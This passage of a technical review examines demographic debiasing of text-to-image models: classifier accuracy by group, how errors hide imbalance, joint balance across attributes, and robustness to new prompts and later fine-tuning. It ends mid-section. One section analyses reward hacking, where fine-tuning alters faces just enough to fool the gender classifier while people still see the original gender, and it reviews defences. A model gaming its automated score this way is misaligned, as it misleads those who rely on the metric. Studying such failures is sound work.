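| Black | 81.9 | 91.9 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| East Asian | 65.3 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 93.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 76.8 | 92.3 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Latino | 84.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 96.0 |
| Indian | 86.6 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 94.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 92.4 | 87.4 | 99.1 | 94.6 |

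The version trained on CelebA labelled more than a third of East Asian men as women. Kärkkäinen and Joo attribute its tendency to predict "female" to the larger number of women in CelebA. It classified 97.1% of CelebA's own photographs correctly, and generated portraits probably look more like those than like protest pictures, so its error rate in debiasing experiments should be lower than in the table. The errors still matter because Shen and colleagues used CelebA to train the gender classifier in their loss.

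CLIP is better at classifying gender. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports an accuracy above 95% for every race category in FairFace. But *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) found differences between groups when it tested fine-tuned versions of CLIP. The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random face of one gender above a random face of the other, was 99.8% for white faces and about 95% for Black faces. The differences between age groups were larger.

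For generated images of people, rather than photographs, *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) compared CLIP's gender labels with human labels and found very high precision and recall for both men and women. However, each image was meant to show a particular gender, so the set probably contained few ambiguous faces.

Age is much harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues used FairFace classifiers to score ITI-GEN on nine age groups. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests on new photographs, the FairFace version put only 53.6% of people in the right age group, and only 42.7% of those aged 30 to 49. An even spread of ages measured with these classifiers could therefore hide many classification errors.

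### Race categories or skin tone

FairFace's race labels vary in accuracy even more than its gender labels. On the same new photographs, it correctly classified 92.8% of white people, 81.5% of Black people, 76.4% of East Asians, 74.2% of Middle Eastern people and 61.1% of Indians, but only 37.6% of Southeast Asians and 24.7% of Latinos.

Shen and colleagues also report that their classifiers struggled to separate some of FairFace's categories (they say there are eight, but list seven), so they merged the categories into four. Merging makes the labels more reliable. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's results, accuracy rises to 88.3% when East and Southeast Asians form one group, because confusing the two no longer counts as an error.

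The drawback of merging categories is that the loss can't distinguish the groups within them. Shen and colleagues' target gives 25% of images to white, Middle Eastern and Latino people combined, so a generator that fills this quarter entirely with white people meets it. Merging also changes what "equal" means. An even split over FairFace's seven categories would give those three groups 43% of the images and Indians 14%, whereas the four-way split gives 25% to the three groups combined and 25% to Indians.

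Zhang and colleagues used skin tone instead of race, although FairFace provides race labels. They argue that skin tone is easier to infer from pixels, while racial identities are social concepts that are neither fixed nor biological. Skin tone also varies widely among people who identify with the same race.

Kärkkäinen and Joo had argued the opposite four years earlier. They noted that lighting changes how skin colour appears and that a person's skin colour varies over time. Their main objection was that race has more dimensions than skin colour, which has only one. In their data, skin colour could not distinguish East Asian people from white people.

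Lighting affects the usual measurement, the individual typology angle, in an obvious way:

ITA = (180/π) · arctan[(L* − 50) / b*]

Here L* is the lightness of the skin and b* its yellowness. If b* is 18 and dimmer light lowers L* from 60 to 50, the angle falls from 29° to 0°, far enough to skip a whole category under the usual cut-offs.

Zhang and colleagues took their skin-tone references from FAIR because its computer-generated faces come with albedo maps, which record skin colour without the lighting. They calculated the angle from each map and sorted the faces into six types, from very light to dark. Stable Diffusion's images have no such maps, so the researchers scored them by combining existing skin-tone estimators with the Fitzpatrick scale. They acknowledge that an accurate scale is extremely difficult to obtain.

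The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and began as a dermatologist's way of classifying how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk scale, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the people Stable Diffusion generates cluster around the middle few tones of the Monk scale. Classifying skin only as "light" or "dark" could make such a cluster look balanced, if half the people fell just on each side of the dividing line.

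Measuring race reveals different failures from measuring skin tone. A generator can produce an even spread of skin tones without ever drawing an East Asian face. It can also produce an even spread of races while giving every Black person light skin.

### How errors can hide an imbalance

A classifier's mistakes would do little harm if they cancelled out. When it is worse on men than on women, they don't. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the share of women that a classifier will report on average:

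measured share = p · α_w + (1 − p) · (1 − α_m)

The true share of women is p, and α_w and α_m are the classifier's accuracies on women and men. The first term counts the women it labels correctly, and the second counts the men it mistakes for women.

Suppose a generator draws 100 East Asian people, 70 men and 30 women, and the classifier is as accurate as the CelebA version in the table above, at 93.9% on women and 65.3% on men.

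| True gender | People | Labelled as women | Labelled as men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 28.2 | 1.8 |
| Men | 70 | 24.3 | 45.7 |
| All | 100 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

The true gap between the genders is 40 percentage points, but the classifier reports 5. A generator that drew 50 men and 50 women would appear more skewed, because the classifier would report 64% women. Using this classifier for training is riskier than using it only for measurement, because a method that adjusted the generator until the measured split was even would stop when the true share of women was about 26%.

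If the accuracies are known, the formula can be turned around to recover the true share:

p = [measured share − (1 − α_m)] / (α_w + α_m − 1)

In the example, the denominator is 0.592, and (0.525 − 0.347) / 0.592 recovers the 30%. Dividing by 0.592 also multiplies any sampling error by 1.7, so measuring with a poor classifier takes more images even after correction.

Teo and colleagues tested this on generated faces that paid workers had labelled, about 9,000 from each of two GANs and 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from one of the GANs, StyleGAN2. A classifier that was 80.1% accurate on women and 91.9% accurate on men gave an estimate of 53.2%, which the correction raised to 63.6%. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% still gave an estimate of only 61%.

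The errors were smaller on Stable Diffusion. With the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", 18.6% of the people were women, and CLIP classified 20.3% as women. Teo and colleagues report this difference of 1.7 percentage points as a 9.14% error because they divide by the true share. None of their four prompts produced a larger error. For gender balance in clear portraits, CLIP's errors are therefore small compared with the improvements reported for the better debiasing methods. The same can't be assumed for race, given accuracies like 24.7%.

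Teo and colleagues also question older results. They calculate that importance reweighting improved gender fairness by 2.35% over its baseline, less than the smallest error they found for the GANs, 4.98%. The 2.35% figure evidently comes from a different comparison than the much larger reductions that Choi and colleagues reported. The argument is weaker than it seems, because when one classifier scores both models, its errors shift both measurements in the same direction. A real difference in the share of women shrinks but keeps its sign. The errors can still change which model seems closer to an even split, as the East Asian example shows.

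### Faces that change only for the classifier

Fine-tuning can also cause systematic classifier mistakes, because the loss falls whenever the classifier's label changes, even if a person would still label the image the same way. When Shen and colleagues trained the U-Net, the classifier labeled some of its images as one gender, but they looked like the other to people.

A well-known weakness of this kind is the adversarial example, an image with a small, often invisible change that makes a classifier give a different answer. An attacker finds one by following the classifier's gradient while keeping the change as small as possible. Shen and colleagues' training is similar, because the alignment loss passes the classifier's gradient to the generator and the similarity loss penalises departures from the original picture. The easiest way to satisfy both losses is to change the man's face just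 enough to get the label "female". Consistent with this, the U-Net version's images stayed unusually close to the originals.

Recent work on reward hacking makes the same connection. Reward hacking happens when training raises an automated score but the images don't get better. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat it as a form of adversarial attack. They define the sharpness of a reward r as the average amount by which it can drop when an image x changes slightly:

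S = E[ r(x) − min_{‖δ‖≤ρ} r(x + δ) ]

Here δ is a small change to the pixels and ρ limits its size. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise one automated preference score and tracked two others. As sharpness increased, the other two scores tended to fall, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Those two scores also come from models, so they only approximate people's preferences.

Their remedy is to train on the worst score in an image's neighbourhood instead of the score of the image itself. Finding the exact minimum is expensive, so they take one step against the gradient:

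r_flat(x) ≈ r(x − ρ · ∇r / ‖∇r‖)

They also apply a similar disturbance to the generator's weights during training, and the two work best together. If the method were applied to gender, r would be the classifier's probability for the target category. A face that is plainly a woman's should keep its label after such a disturbance, while a man's face that is labeled a woman's only because a few pixels were altered should lose that label.

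*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for disagreement between scores. It reports that generators often find "adversarial solutions", such as extreme saturation or visual noise. For each image, the method calculates what fraction of the batch it beats on the score used in training, then subtracts the average fraction it beats on two other scores. Images with a large difference are treated as suspect. Penalising only the most suspect 10% or so of each batch for departing from a reference model was enough to prevent reward hacking.

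Neither paper tested demographic classifiers, so the explanation for Shen and colleagues' faces is an analogy, although a close one. It also explains why training the U-Net degrades the faces more than training the text encoder does. The U-Net controls the image's fine detail, including the low-level patterns that can mislead a classifier. Training the text encoder changes only the vectors that a frozen U-Net receives, and that U-Net still generates faces as it learned to from real photographs.

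### Checks on the classifier

Shen and colleagues scored their models with different classifiers from the ones in the loss. This was a sensible precaution, but it didn't expose the problem, since the U-Net version still scored about as well as the text-encoder version. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another, especially if both were trained on similar photographs. A scoring classifier with a different architecture and training data would be a stronger test. CLIP and a FairFace network, for instance, make different mistakes. It would be worth reporting how often they disagree before and after debiasing, even when both find an even split.

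Shen and colleagues argue that their remedy, tuning the text encoder instead of the U-Net, encourages the model to keep representing gender and race holistically. Their evidence is a comparison of example images. It shows that the fault occurs in the U-Net version, but not how often, or how completely tuning the text encoder avoids it.

Only human labellers can confirm that people see a generated face as a woman's. Labelling 200 images by hand estimates the share of women with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank methods with similar results, but it would reveal a method that mostly changes the classifier's output rather than how the faces look to people.

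Human labels are also needed for the correction formula to be reliable on a fine-tuned model. Teo and colleagues measured accuracies on real photographs and found that they were similar on generated faces, but none of their generators had been trained against the classifier that scored them. If fine-tuning has led a U-Net to produce images that the classifier mislabels more often than photographs, the standard correction will miss those additional errors. It would be better to label a few hundred of the debiased model's own images by hand, estimate the accuracies from those, and apply the correction to the rest.

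### People outside the categories

One objection to these classifiers is that the categories themselves are wrong, and greater accuracy would not resolve it. A classifier with two genders and four races has no category for non-binary people and must assign people of mixed descent to a single race. Gender identity isn't visible in a face, so an image classifier can at most learn what its labellers thought men and women look like.

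Shen and colleagues say that representing non-binary people is beyond the scope of their work, because it is unclear how to depict such identities and no public datasets exist. They acknowledge the same shortcoming for people of mixed race. They add that a classifier trained on faces ignores everything else about a person and may marginalise people whose features are atypical of their group. The CLIP researchers used FairFace's labels to allow comparison with earlier work, but say they do not endorse "such reductive categories".

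The categories limit what the researchers could measure, as both replies acknowledge, but in fine-tuning they also change who appears in the images. The alignment loss pushes androgynous faces to look more clearly like a man or a woman, except in the few images that get no target. A generator could reach perfect gender balance while producing fewer people who look like neither stereotype than before fine-tuning, and no score in the published comparisons would show the decrease.

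Shen and colleagues mention one alternative, relying on what the generator has learned about each group, but doubt that it would be free of stereotypes. Parihar and colleagues did something similar for Stable Diffusion by training their predictor on images of "a male" and "a female". Their method removes the outside classifier from training but keeps the two categories and any associations the generator has learned for each word.

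A measure called Diversity compares how similar images are to one another, without classifying them. Teo and colleagues tested it on faces generated by StyleGAN2. It estimated that 55.0% of the faces were women, when the true share was 64.2%. A classifier built on the same network, VGG-16, was slightly less accurate for gender, at 53.2%, but more accurate than Diversity for black hair. Diversity also needs a control set with fair representation, so someone still has to choose the categories when assembling that set.

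SelfDebias comes closest to doing without categories, since it balances clusters that it finds in the generator's own features. But Vardhana and colleagues still had to report the output's balance of gender, race and age to show that the clusters had made it fairer.

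## Balancing several attributes at once

A generator can meet a 50/50 target for gender and another for race while drawing only two kinds of people. Suppose it produces these 100 images:

| | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In a set of 50 images of white women and 50 of Black men, half the people are women and half are Black, but there are no Black women or white men. The set has marginal balance, meaning that the totals for each attribute match the target. Joint balance also requires the combinations to match, which here means 25 images of each of the four. With only the totals fixed, the number of white women can be anything from 0 to 50, and it determines the other three counts.

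KL divergence from an even split separates the two kinds of imbalance exactly:

D(gender and race) = D(gender) + D(race) + I(gender; race)

The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much a person's gender reveals about their race. It is zero when the two are independent. In the table, D(gender) and D(race) are both zero and I is ln 2, or 0.69, which is half the highest possible score for four groups. A paper that reports only single-attribute scores leaves this term out.

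With three attributes, even balancing every pair can leave some groups out. Suppose a quarter of the images show old Black women, a quarter young white women, a quarter young Black men and a quarter old white men. Every pair of attributes is balanced, but four of the eight possible groups, such as young Black women, never appear.

The number of groups is the product of the number of categories in each attribute. Two genders and four racial categories make 8 groups, and dividing each into young and old makes 16. Two genders, six skin tones and nine age groups make 108, so a batch of 100 images can't include one person from each. Classifier errors also compound across attributes. If its errors are independent, a classifier that is right about gender for 95% of faces, race for 80% and age for 60% puts only about 46% of people in the right combined group.

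### Training on one attribute or on both

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one model for gender, one for race and one for the eight combinations of gender and race. The table gives the mean pairwise gaps, which can't exceed 1 for gender, 0.5 for race and 0.25 for the combinations. It also gives the gaps for three lighter methods set to balance both attributes.

| Method | Gender | Race | Eight combinations |
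|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Fine-tuned on gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned on race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Ethical Intervention on both | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Unified Concept Editing on both | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| DebiasVL on both | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Training on gender alone barely changed the score for combinations of gender and race. If one racial category dominates and the other three are equally rare, a race gap of 0.44 means that 91% of people belong to the dominant category. Balancing gender then mostly changes the ratio of men to women within that category and leaves the six groups of men and women in the other categories almost empty.

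Training to balance race alone clearly did not narrow the gender gap. The evidence that it widened the gap is weaker. The rise from 0.67 to 0.74 could be chance, because each average has a standard error of about 0.04 across the 50 test occupations.

The joint model's target was 12.5% of the images for each of the eight groups. Its gaps of 0.16, 0.09 and 0.06 are not far above the 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03 that a perfectly balanced generator would score by chance. It also beat the single-attribute models on their own attributes, but training on combinations may not be the reason, because it trained for longer and used a gender classifier trained on FairFace instead of CelebA. Its images changed more, with a CLIP-I similarity to the originals of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for the gender model and 0.73 for the race model.

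DebiasVL's score of 0.24 is almost the maximum. For a typical occupation, nearly all the people it generated had the same gender and racial category.

### An age target within each group

Joint training also reduced the share of people whom the classifier labelled old from 20.2% to 14.7%, although the loss did not include age. A change in the gender mix could explain this. If the generator made 25% of men and 5% of women look old, 20.2% of people would look old when 76% were men, but only 15% when half were men. These rates are invented, but they show how a generator's age stereotypes can change the age mix when only the gender mix has changed.

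Shen and colleagues then added a target of 25% old people. An overall target of 25% could fail in the same way as the 50/50 targets in the first table. If every Black person were old and everyone else young, exactly 25% of the people would be old and all eight combinations of gender and race could still have equal shares. The researchers were concerned about a similar outcome, with young white women and old Black men, so they set the age target within each group:

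P(old | gender, race) = 0.25, for all eight groups

This sets targets for 16 combinations of gender, race and age, with 3.1% of images for each older group and 9.4% for each younger one. In a training batch of 40 images, each combination of gender and race would have five people on average, of whom 1.25 should be older, so a single batch gives only a rough estimate of the age mix within that group. Training took 56 hours on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 48 hours for gender and race alone.

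Of the people the new model generated, 24.8% were old. Its gaps for gender, race and their combinations were 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06, almost the same as before. Adding the extra target barely reduced similarity to the original images, with CLIP-I falling from 0.67 to 0.66.

However, the paper reports the age share overall and by occupation, not within each gender and race group, so readers can't tell from the published numbers whether the conditional target prevented the stereotype it was designed to prevent. The age labels are also uncertain, because the boundary between young and old is at about 39, in the middle of the 30-to-49 range, where the FairFace classifier put fewer than half of people in the right age group.

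### Adding up tokens and predictors

ITI-GEN combines attributes by adding their tokens together. For an old woman with dark skin, the prompt is

P = [T; S_woman + S_dark + S_old]

where T is the user's prompt. The number of token sets grows by addition, while the number of prompts grows by multiplication, so 17 sets are enough for the 108 combinations of gender, skin tone and age. Zhang and colleagues could also combine tokens learned from different collections, such as CelebA for gender and FAIR for skin tone.

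ITI-GEN generates the same number of images from every combined prompt, but the images may not show the requested combinations. The training loss doesn't measure each combination separately. To learn the tokens for "woman", it averages the prompt vectors over all the combinations that include a woman, and this average can be right even if the prompt for an old woman with eyeglasses is wrong.

The next table gives the KL divergence (D) from an even split across all K combinations of attributes. The numbers in parentheses, calculated for this report as K·e^(−D), convert each divergence to an equivalent number of equally common groups.

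| Attributes | Groups | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Plain words | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and age | 4 | 0.882 (1.7) | 0.0035 (4.0) | 0.00013 (4.0) |
| Gender, age and eyeglasses | 8 | 1.187 (2.4) | 0.399 (5.4) | 0.061 (7.5) |
| Gender, age, eyeglasses and smiling | 16 | 1.406 (3.9) | 0.476 (9.9) | 0.094 (14.6) |

With four attributes, which define 16 groups, the unmodified model's images are about as varied as if it drew only four groups, while ITI-GEN's are nearly as varied as if it drew all 16. Plain-language prompts work well for gender and age but again fail on eyeglasses. The comparison doesn't include negative prompts, which solved the eyeglasses problem in the later reproducibility study.

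ITI-GEN's separate scores for the four attributes add up to only about 0.003, so nearly all of the 0.094 in the four-attribute example seems to come from combining them. This could be because tokens that work alone interfere with each other, or because the generator produces some combinations more readily than others. The comparison is rough because the separate scores are averages over five prompts, while the four-attribute example uses one.

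Some combinations of attributes are hard to generate. Zhang and colleagues tested attributes that occur together with varying frequency in CelebA and found that the generator could hardly draw men with heavy makeup, which they attribute to the rarity of such images. They also tried placing the token sets one after another instead of adding them, but this lowered image quality and sometimes failed to produce women with eyeglasses.

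In its main experiments, distribution guidance controls the overall balance of each attribute but not combinations of them. Parihar and colleagues used one predictor for gender and one for race, each with a 50/50 target, and added both predictors' corrections to the h-space. Each predictor averages over the whole batch, so a batch of 50 white women and 50 Black men would meet both targets and receive no correction.

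| Attributes | Fairness discrepancy, unguided | Fairness discrepancy, guided |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 0.256 | 0.075 |
| Race and eyeglasses | 0.292 | 0.101 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.214 | 0.057 |

These scores average over single attributes, so they don't measure combinations, but they show whether two corrections interfere with each other. Corrections for gender and race apparently don't, since guiding the attributes separately gave an average discrepancy of 0.081. For gender and eyeglasses, the average was about 0.03 with separate guidance and 0.057 with joint guidance.

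In a supplementary experiment, the target is an equal share of every combination of attributes. The paper doesn't explain how the predictors are used for this target. One option would be to multiply each image's probabilities for "woman" and "Black", then average over the batch to estimate the share of Black women without training another predictor.

The supplement's scores fell from 0.684 to 0.224 for gender and race, and from 0.768 to 0.408 for gender, race and eyeglasses. These scores could be sums of the absolute differences in share, though they don't fit the usual fairness discrepancy. All 15 of the supplement's scores for combinations are even multiples of 0.001, as such sums would be for 1,000 images. If they are such sums, the share of images that would have to change group fell from 34% to 11% for two attributes, but only from 38% to 20% for three.

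Importance reweighting needs no extra rule for combinations of attributes, because it shifts the output toward the whole mix of people in the reference set. If the reference set has no Black women, reweighting will also tend to remove them from the output.

### Shifts in attributes that nobody targeted

The drop in older people was an accidental finding. Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, looked for such shifts systematically. They used ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to balance eight attributes (gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, clothing, emotion, and indoor or outdoor environment) one at a time for 26 occupations. They then put multiple-choice questions about each image to a vision-language model, MiniGPT-v2. In 29.4% of cases, balancing one attribute moved another further from an even split.

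The 29.4% figure counts every worsening, however small. In a sample of 48 images, the study's usual size, a 50% share typically varies by about seven percentage points by chance. Even if balancing one attribute had no effect on the others, chance could make as many as half of them look slightly worse. The figure therefore doesn't show that serious side effects are common. Comparing the size of each shift with the variation between repeated runs would give stronger evidence.

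Shukla and colleagues also developed BiasConnect, a tool that predicts these shifts without debiasing the model. To find out how balancing gender would affect the age of musicians, it does the following:

1. It generates images of "a musician" and measures their age mix.
2. It generates equal numbers of images of male and female musicians and measures the age mix of the combined set.
3. It compares the two age mixes with the target.

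The result is the intersectional sensitivity of attribute y to balancing attribute x:

IS_xy = w_y(original) − w_y(balanced on x)

Here w_y is the distance of attribute y from its target, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible skew. A positive score means balancing x improves y, and a negative score means it worsens y. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, varying librarians' clothing improved their mix of emotions (0.31). For athletes, varying ethnicity worsened the gender mix (−0.40) because the South Asian athletes were mostly men.

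The distance w is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move between categories and how far. This suits age groups, which have a natural order. The paper's formula also requires numerical distances between ethnicities or emotions, so scores for these attributes may depend on the order in which a program lists the categories.

The researchers validated BiasConnect by comparing its predictions with the shifts that ITI-GEN caused. The correlation averaged 0.65 and reached 0.91 for musicians. A second test used edited prompts instead of ITI-GEN and gave a correlation of 0.95, but this is weak evidence because BiasConnect makes its predictions from similar prompts. The predictions are also sensitive to labelling errors. When the researchers changed 5% of MiniGPT-v2's answers, the scores changed by 10%.

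Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the target mix. The researchers replaced the even split with the mix in 48 photos of computer programmers from Google Images, most of whom were dressed informally. With this target, the effect of varying clothing on the clothing score changed from +0.88 to −0.79 for the generator Kandinsky 2.2.

A method can score positively and still create a new stereotype. The librarians in informal clothes looked happier, so mixing formal and informal clothes also produced a more even mix of emotions, but one in which emotion depends on clothing. In the extreme case, half the librarians would be formally dressed and serious, and the other half informally dressed and happy. Clothing and emotion would each be more balanced, even though no librarian would be both formally dressed and happy.

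Park and colleagues found that naming one attribute increases the skew in the others, so side effects may be hard to avoid. Any method that balances gender by producing "a female engineer" half the time may also make the women it shows less varied in other attributes.

### Choosing which attribute to correct

InterMit, from the same paper, uses these predictions to decide which attribute to correct next. The user selects several attributes and gives each a priority p_j, with the priorities adding up to 1. The remaining bias is the weighted average

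τ = Σ_j p_j · w_j

If τ is above a threshold, which Shukla and colleagues set at 0.35, the program calculates Σ_j p_j · IS_ij for each attribute i and corrects the one with the highest total. It then generates new images and repeats the process until τ falls below the threshold.

The researchers say InterMit can work with any method that corrects attributes one after another. The version they tested edits prompts and requires no training. After correcting environment and clothing for nurses, for example, it uses four prompts equally often, one for each combination of indoor or outdoor setting and formal or informal clothes.

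They compared it with ITI-GEN on Stable Diffusion 1.4, choosing two to five attributes at random for each occupation.

| Measure | ITI-GEN | InterMit |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining bias (τ) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Attributes corrected, on average | 3.15 | 2.38 |
| Automated image quality | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Images that contain a person | 92.8% | 99% |

The comparison with ITI-GEN changes two things at once, because InterMit chooses the attributes and also replaces learned tokens with plain words. A fairer test would apply the same prompt edits to every selected attribute, or let InterMit choose the order for ITI-GEN. The averages also hide failures such as the result for chefs, where a bias of 0.69 remained after InterMit corrected both selected attributes, disability and emotion.

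InterMit controls combinations only among the attributes it corrects. Its score is an average over single attributes, so it can't detect missing combinations, even when skipping an attribute causes them. In one of the paper's examples, age and ethnicity had equal priority, and correcting ethnicity alone brought the average below the threshold, so InterMit stopped without correcting age. If the age mix improved because the prompts for some ethnicities produced older people, the images had more varied ages but also a new link between age and ethnicity.

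## Unseen prompts and later fine-tuning

A developer who debiases a generator can't predict what users will type. Someone may also fine-tune the model again, for example to draw in an anime style, and the ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for demographic balance. A correction can work on new prompts and still fade in later training, so developers need to test separately for unseen prompts and for later fine-tuning.

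### From one template to free-form prompts

The main experiments by Shen and colleagues tested new occupations, but always in the training template, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". They tested more natural wording with 40 occupation-related captions from the web-image collection LAION-Aesthetics V2, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." They also altered the template to ask for two or three people. The table gives mean pairwise gaps before and after they trained the model on gender and race together.

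| Test prompts | Gender | Race | Eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training template, new occupations | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| Free-form prompts | 0.60 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Two people | 0.46 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.14 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| Three people | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.44 → 0.16 | 0.21 → 0.09 |

(The paper prints the original gender gap on free-form prompts as 1.60. The maximum is 1, so the table assumes 0.60.)

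On free-form prompts the gender gap fell by almost half, but the racial gap fell by only about a quarter. Assuming one racial category dominates and the other three are equally rare, the dominant category's share fell from 88% to 39% with the template and from 84% to 70% with free-form wording. Results also varied between prompts, with the gender gap falling from 0.84 to 0.03 for "A chef in a white coat leans on a table" but only from 0.76 to 0.59 for "portrait of a flamenco dancer".

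Part of the remaining gap may be appropriate, because an even split is the wrong target for some of the 40 prompts. More than a quarter name a place or nationality, such as "singapore wedding photographer", and "scientist in his lab working with chemicals" states a gender. But the racial gap for the chef prompt, which names no place, was still 0.32 after training, down from 0.45.

Fine-tuning also loses much of its lead over lighter methods on free-form prompts. On prompts that followed the template, its racial gap was 0.09, compared with 0.36 for Unified Concept Editing. On free-form prompts, the gaps were 0.30 and 0.36. Fine-tuning kept more of its lead on gender, with a free-form gap of 0.32 compared with 0.51.

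Asking for two or three people is a milder test, because the wording stays close to the template. The scores in the table count only the largest face in each image. When Shen and colleagues counted every face, the gender gap was lower, at 0.18 for two people and 0.16 for three. Some of the difference is because more faces mean less chance variation, but one gender may also tend to appear closer to the camera. Neither score measures whether individual images are mixed, since a model that drew two men in half its images and two women in the other half would have a gap of zero.

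### Widening the training prompts

The loss works with any prompt that produces faces, so a developer can add more kinds of prompt to the training set. Shen and colleagues trained one model on four kinds at once and tested it on new prompts of each kind.

| Kind of prompt | Training prompts | Test prompts | Gender | Race | Eight combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in the template | 1,000 | 50 | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.10 | 0.21 → 0.07 |
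| "A person playing {sport}" | 250 | 50 | 0.56 → 0.37 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.19 → 0.08 |
| Occupations with a style or context | 150 | 19 | 0.41 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.11 |
| Descriptions of a person | 40 | 10 | 0.37 → 0.18 | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.07 |

Adding 150 prompts with a style or context to the training set cut the racial gap on similar new prompts by about half, compared with a quarter for the model trained only on the template. The comparison is rough because the two test sets contain different prompts. The gender gap on these prompts fell by only 0.10, and the true reduction could be considerably larger or smaller because there were 19 test prompts and they vary widely. The gender gap also stayed fairly large for sports.

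The model with wider training had a larger gender gap on templated occupations, 0.23 compared with 0.16 for the model trained on occupations alone. Similarity to the prompt hardly changed for any of the four kinds of prompt.

A correction can also carry over to new prompts for some groups but not others. Shen and colleagues generated 36 images each from the original model and a model debiased on occupations, using the prompt "A beautiful painting of woman by Mandy Jurgens, Trending on artstation". The debiased model still drew women, as the prompt asks, and it drew more Asian women than the original, but no more Black or Indian women. We can't tell from one prompt how common this is, but a smaller overall gap doesn't prove that every group has benefited. The researchers recommend training on a wider range of prompts.

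They also checked for damage to unrelated images, using 19 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. The prompts covered celebrities, animals, landscapes and cartoon characters, and the original and debiased models each generated six images per prompt. Most pairs looked very similar. The debiased model sometimes produced unnatural skin or noisier cartoons, and its pictures of the rapper Snoop Dogg seemed to resemble him less, but the original model occasionally made unnatural images too. These are the lead author's impressions of a small sample.

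### Tokens and predictors on new prompts

An operator can append the same ITI-GEN tokens to any prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this "train-once-for-all" generation. They learned tokens using the prompt "a headshot of a person" and reused them in prompts for lawyers, pilots, fast-food workers and flight attendants. They also learned tokens for colourfulness from photographs of natural scenes and applied them to the prompt "a castle on the cliff".

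The evidence for this reuse is a set of published pictures, with no score for how often the tokens produced the right category on a new prompt. The main results average over five prompts, including "a headshot of a firefighter", but the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers learned new tokens for each one. Teo and colleagues also reused tokens learned with "person" for "A headshot of a doctor", and their evidence is also pictures. Their examples show that reuse is possible, and that the damage from introducing tokens too early can also occur on a new prompt.

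In a later comparison, Tiwary and colleagues list scores for ITI-GEN that correspond to a gender mix of about 53/47 for a person, 55/45 for a doctor and 63/37 for a firefighter. If the same tokens were used for all three prompts, they had less effect where the occupation's stereotype was strong. Hou, Li and Loy tested 24 other occupations and found that gender tokens can carry over much better than age tokens.

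Kim and colleagues tested importance reweighting in Stable Diffusion on only one prompt, "nurse", so their test gives no evidence about new prompts. Distribution guidance has an advantage on new prompts because it can respond to whatever skew they produce. It came closer to balance for doctors than for firefighters. If its predictor makes errors on an oil painting, the guidance will steer toward the wrong mix without any sign of failure.

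### Rewriting weights with a formula

Most evidence about later fine-tuning comes from closed-form edits, which calculate new weights with a formula instead of training them step by step. Unified Concept Editing uses this approach to change the base model's weights in the cross-attention matrices through which the prompt enters the U-Net.

Such an edit can be written as a least-squares problem. Let W₀ be the original matrix and W the new one. Let cᵢ be the text vector of a concept to edit, such as "CEO", and vᵢ the output that the matrix should now give for it, which for debiasing is the old output shifted toward the underrepresented gender. Let c_j be the vectors of concepts that should stay the same. The editor looks for the W that minimises

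Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

The first sum is small when the edited concepts get their new outputs, and the second is small when the other concepts keep their old ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W = (Σᵢ vᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_j W₀ c_j c_jᵀ) · (Σᵢ cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation needs no images and no gradient through the sampler. However, the formula controls only the outputs for the listed vectors. A concept outside both lists changes to the extent that its vector resembles the edited ones. This probably helps explain why Shen and colleagues got weak results from Unified Concept Editing, since they edited 37 occupations and tested 50 mostly different ones.

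The formula also suggests that later training can undo an edit by changing either W itself or the text encoder. If the encoder's vector for "CEO" moves from c to c + δ, the edited matrix's output changes from v to v + Wδ, even though W is unchanged.

### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such edits survive fine-tuning. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. They edited the models with Unified Concept Editing and ReFACT, which rewrites weights in the text encoder to change facts or appearances, such as making "the Prince of Wales" refer to a different person. The gender experiment used only Unified Concept Editing on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because that method produced grey or noisy images on SDXL.

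After editing the model, the researchers fine-tuned it in four ways:

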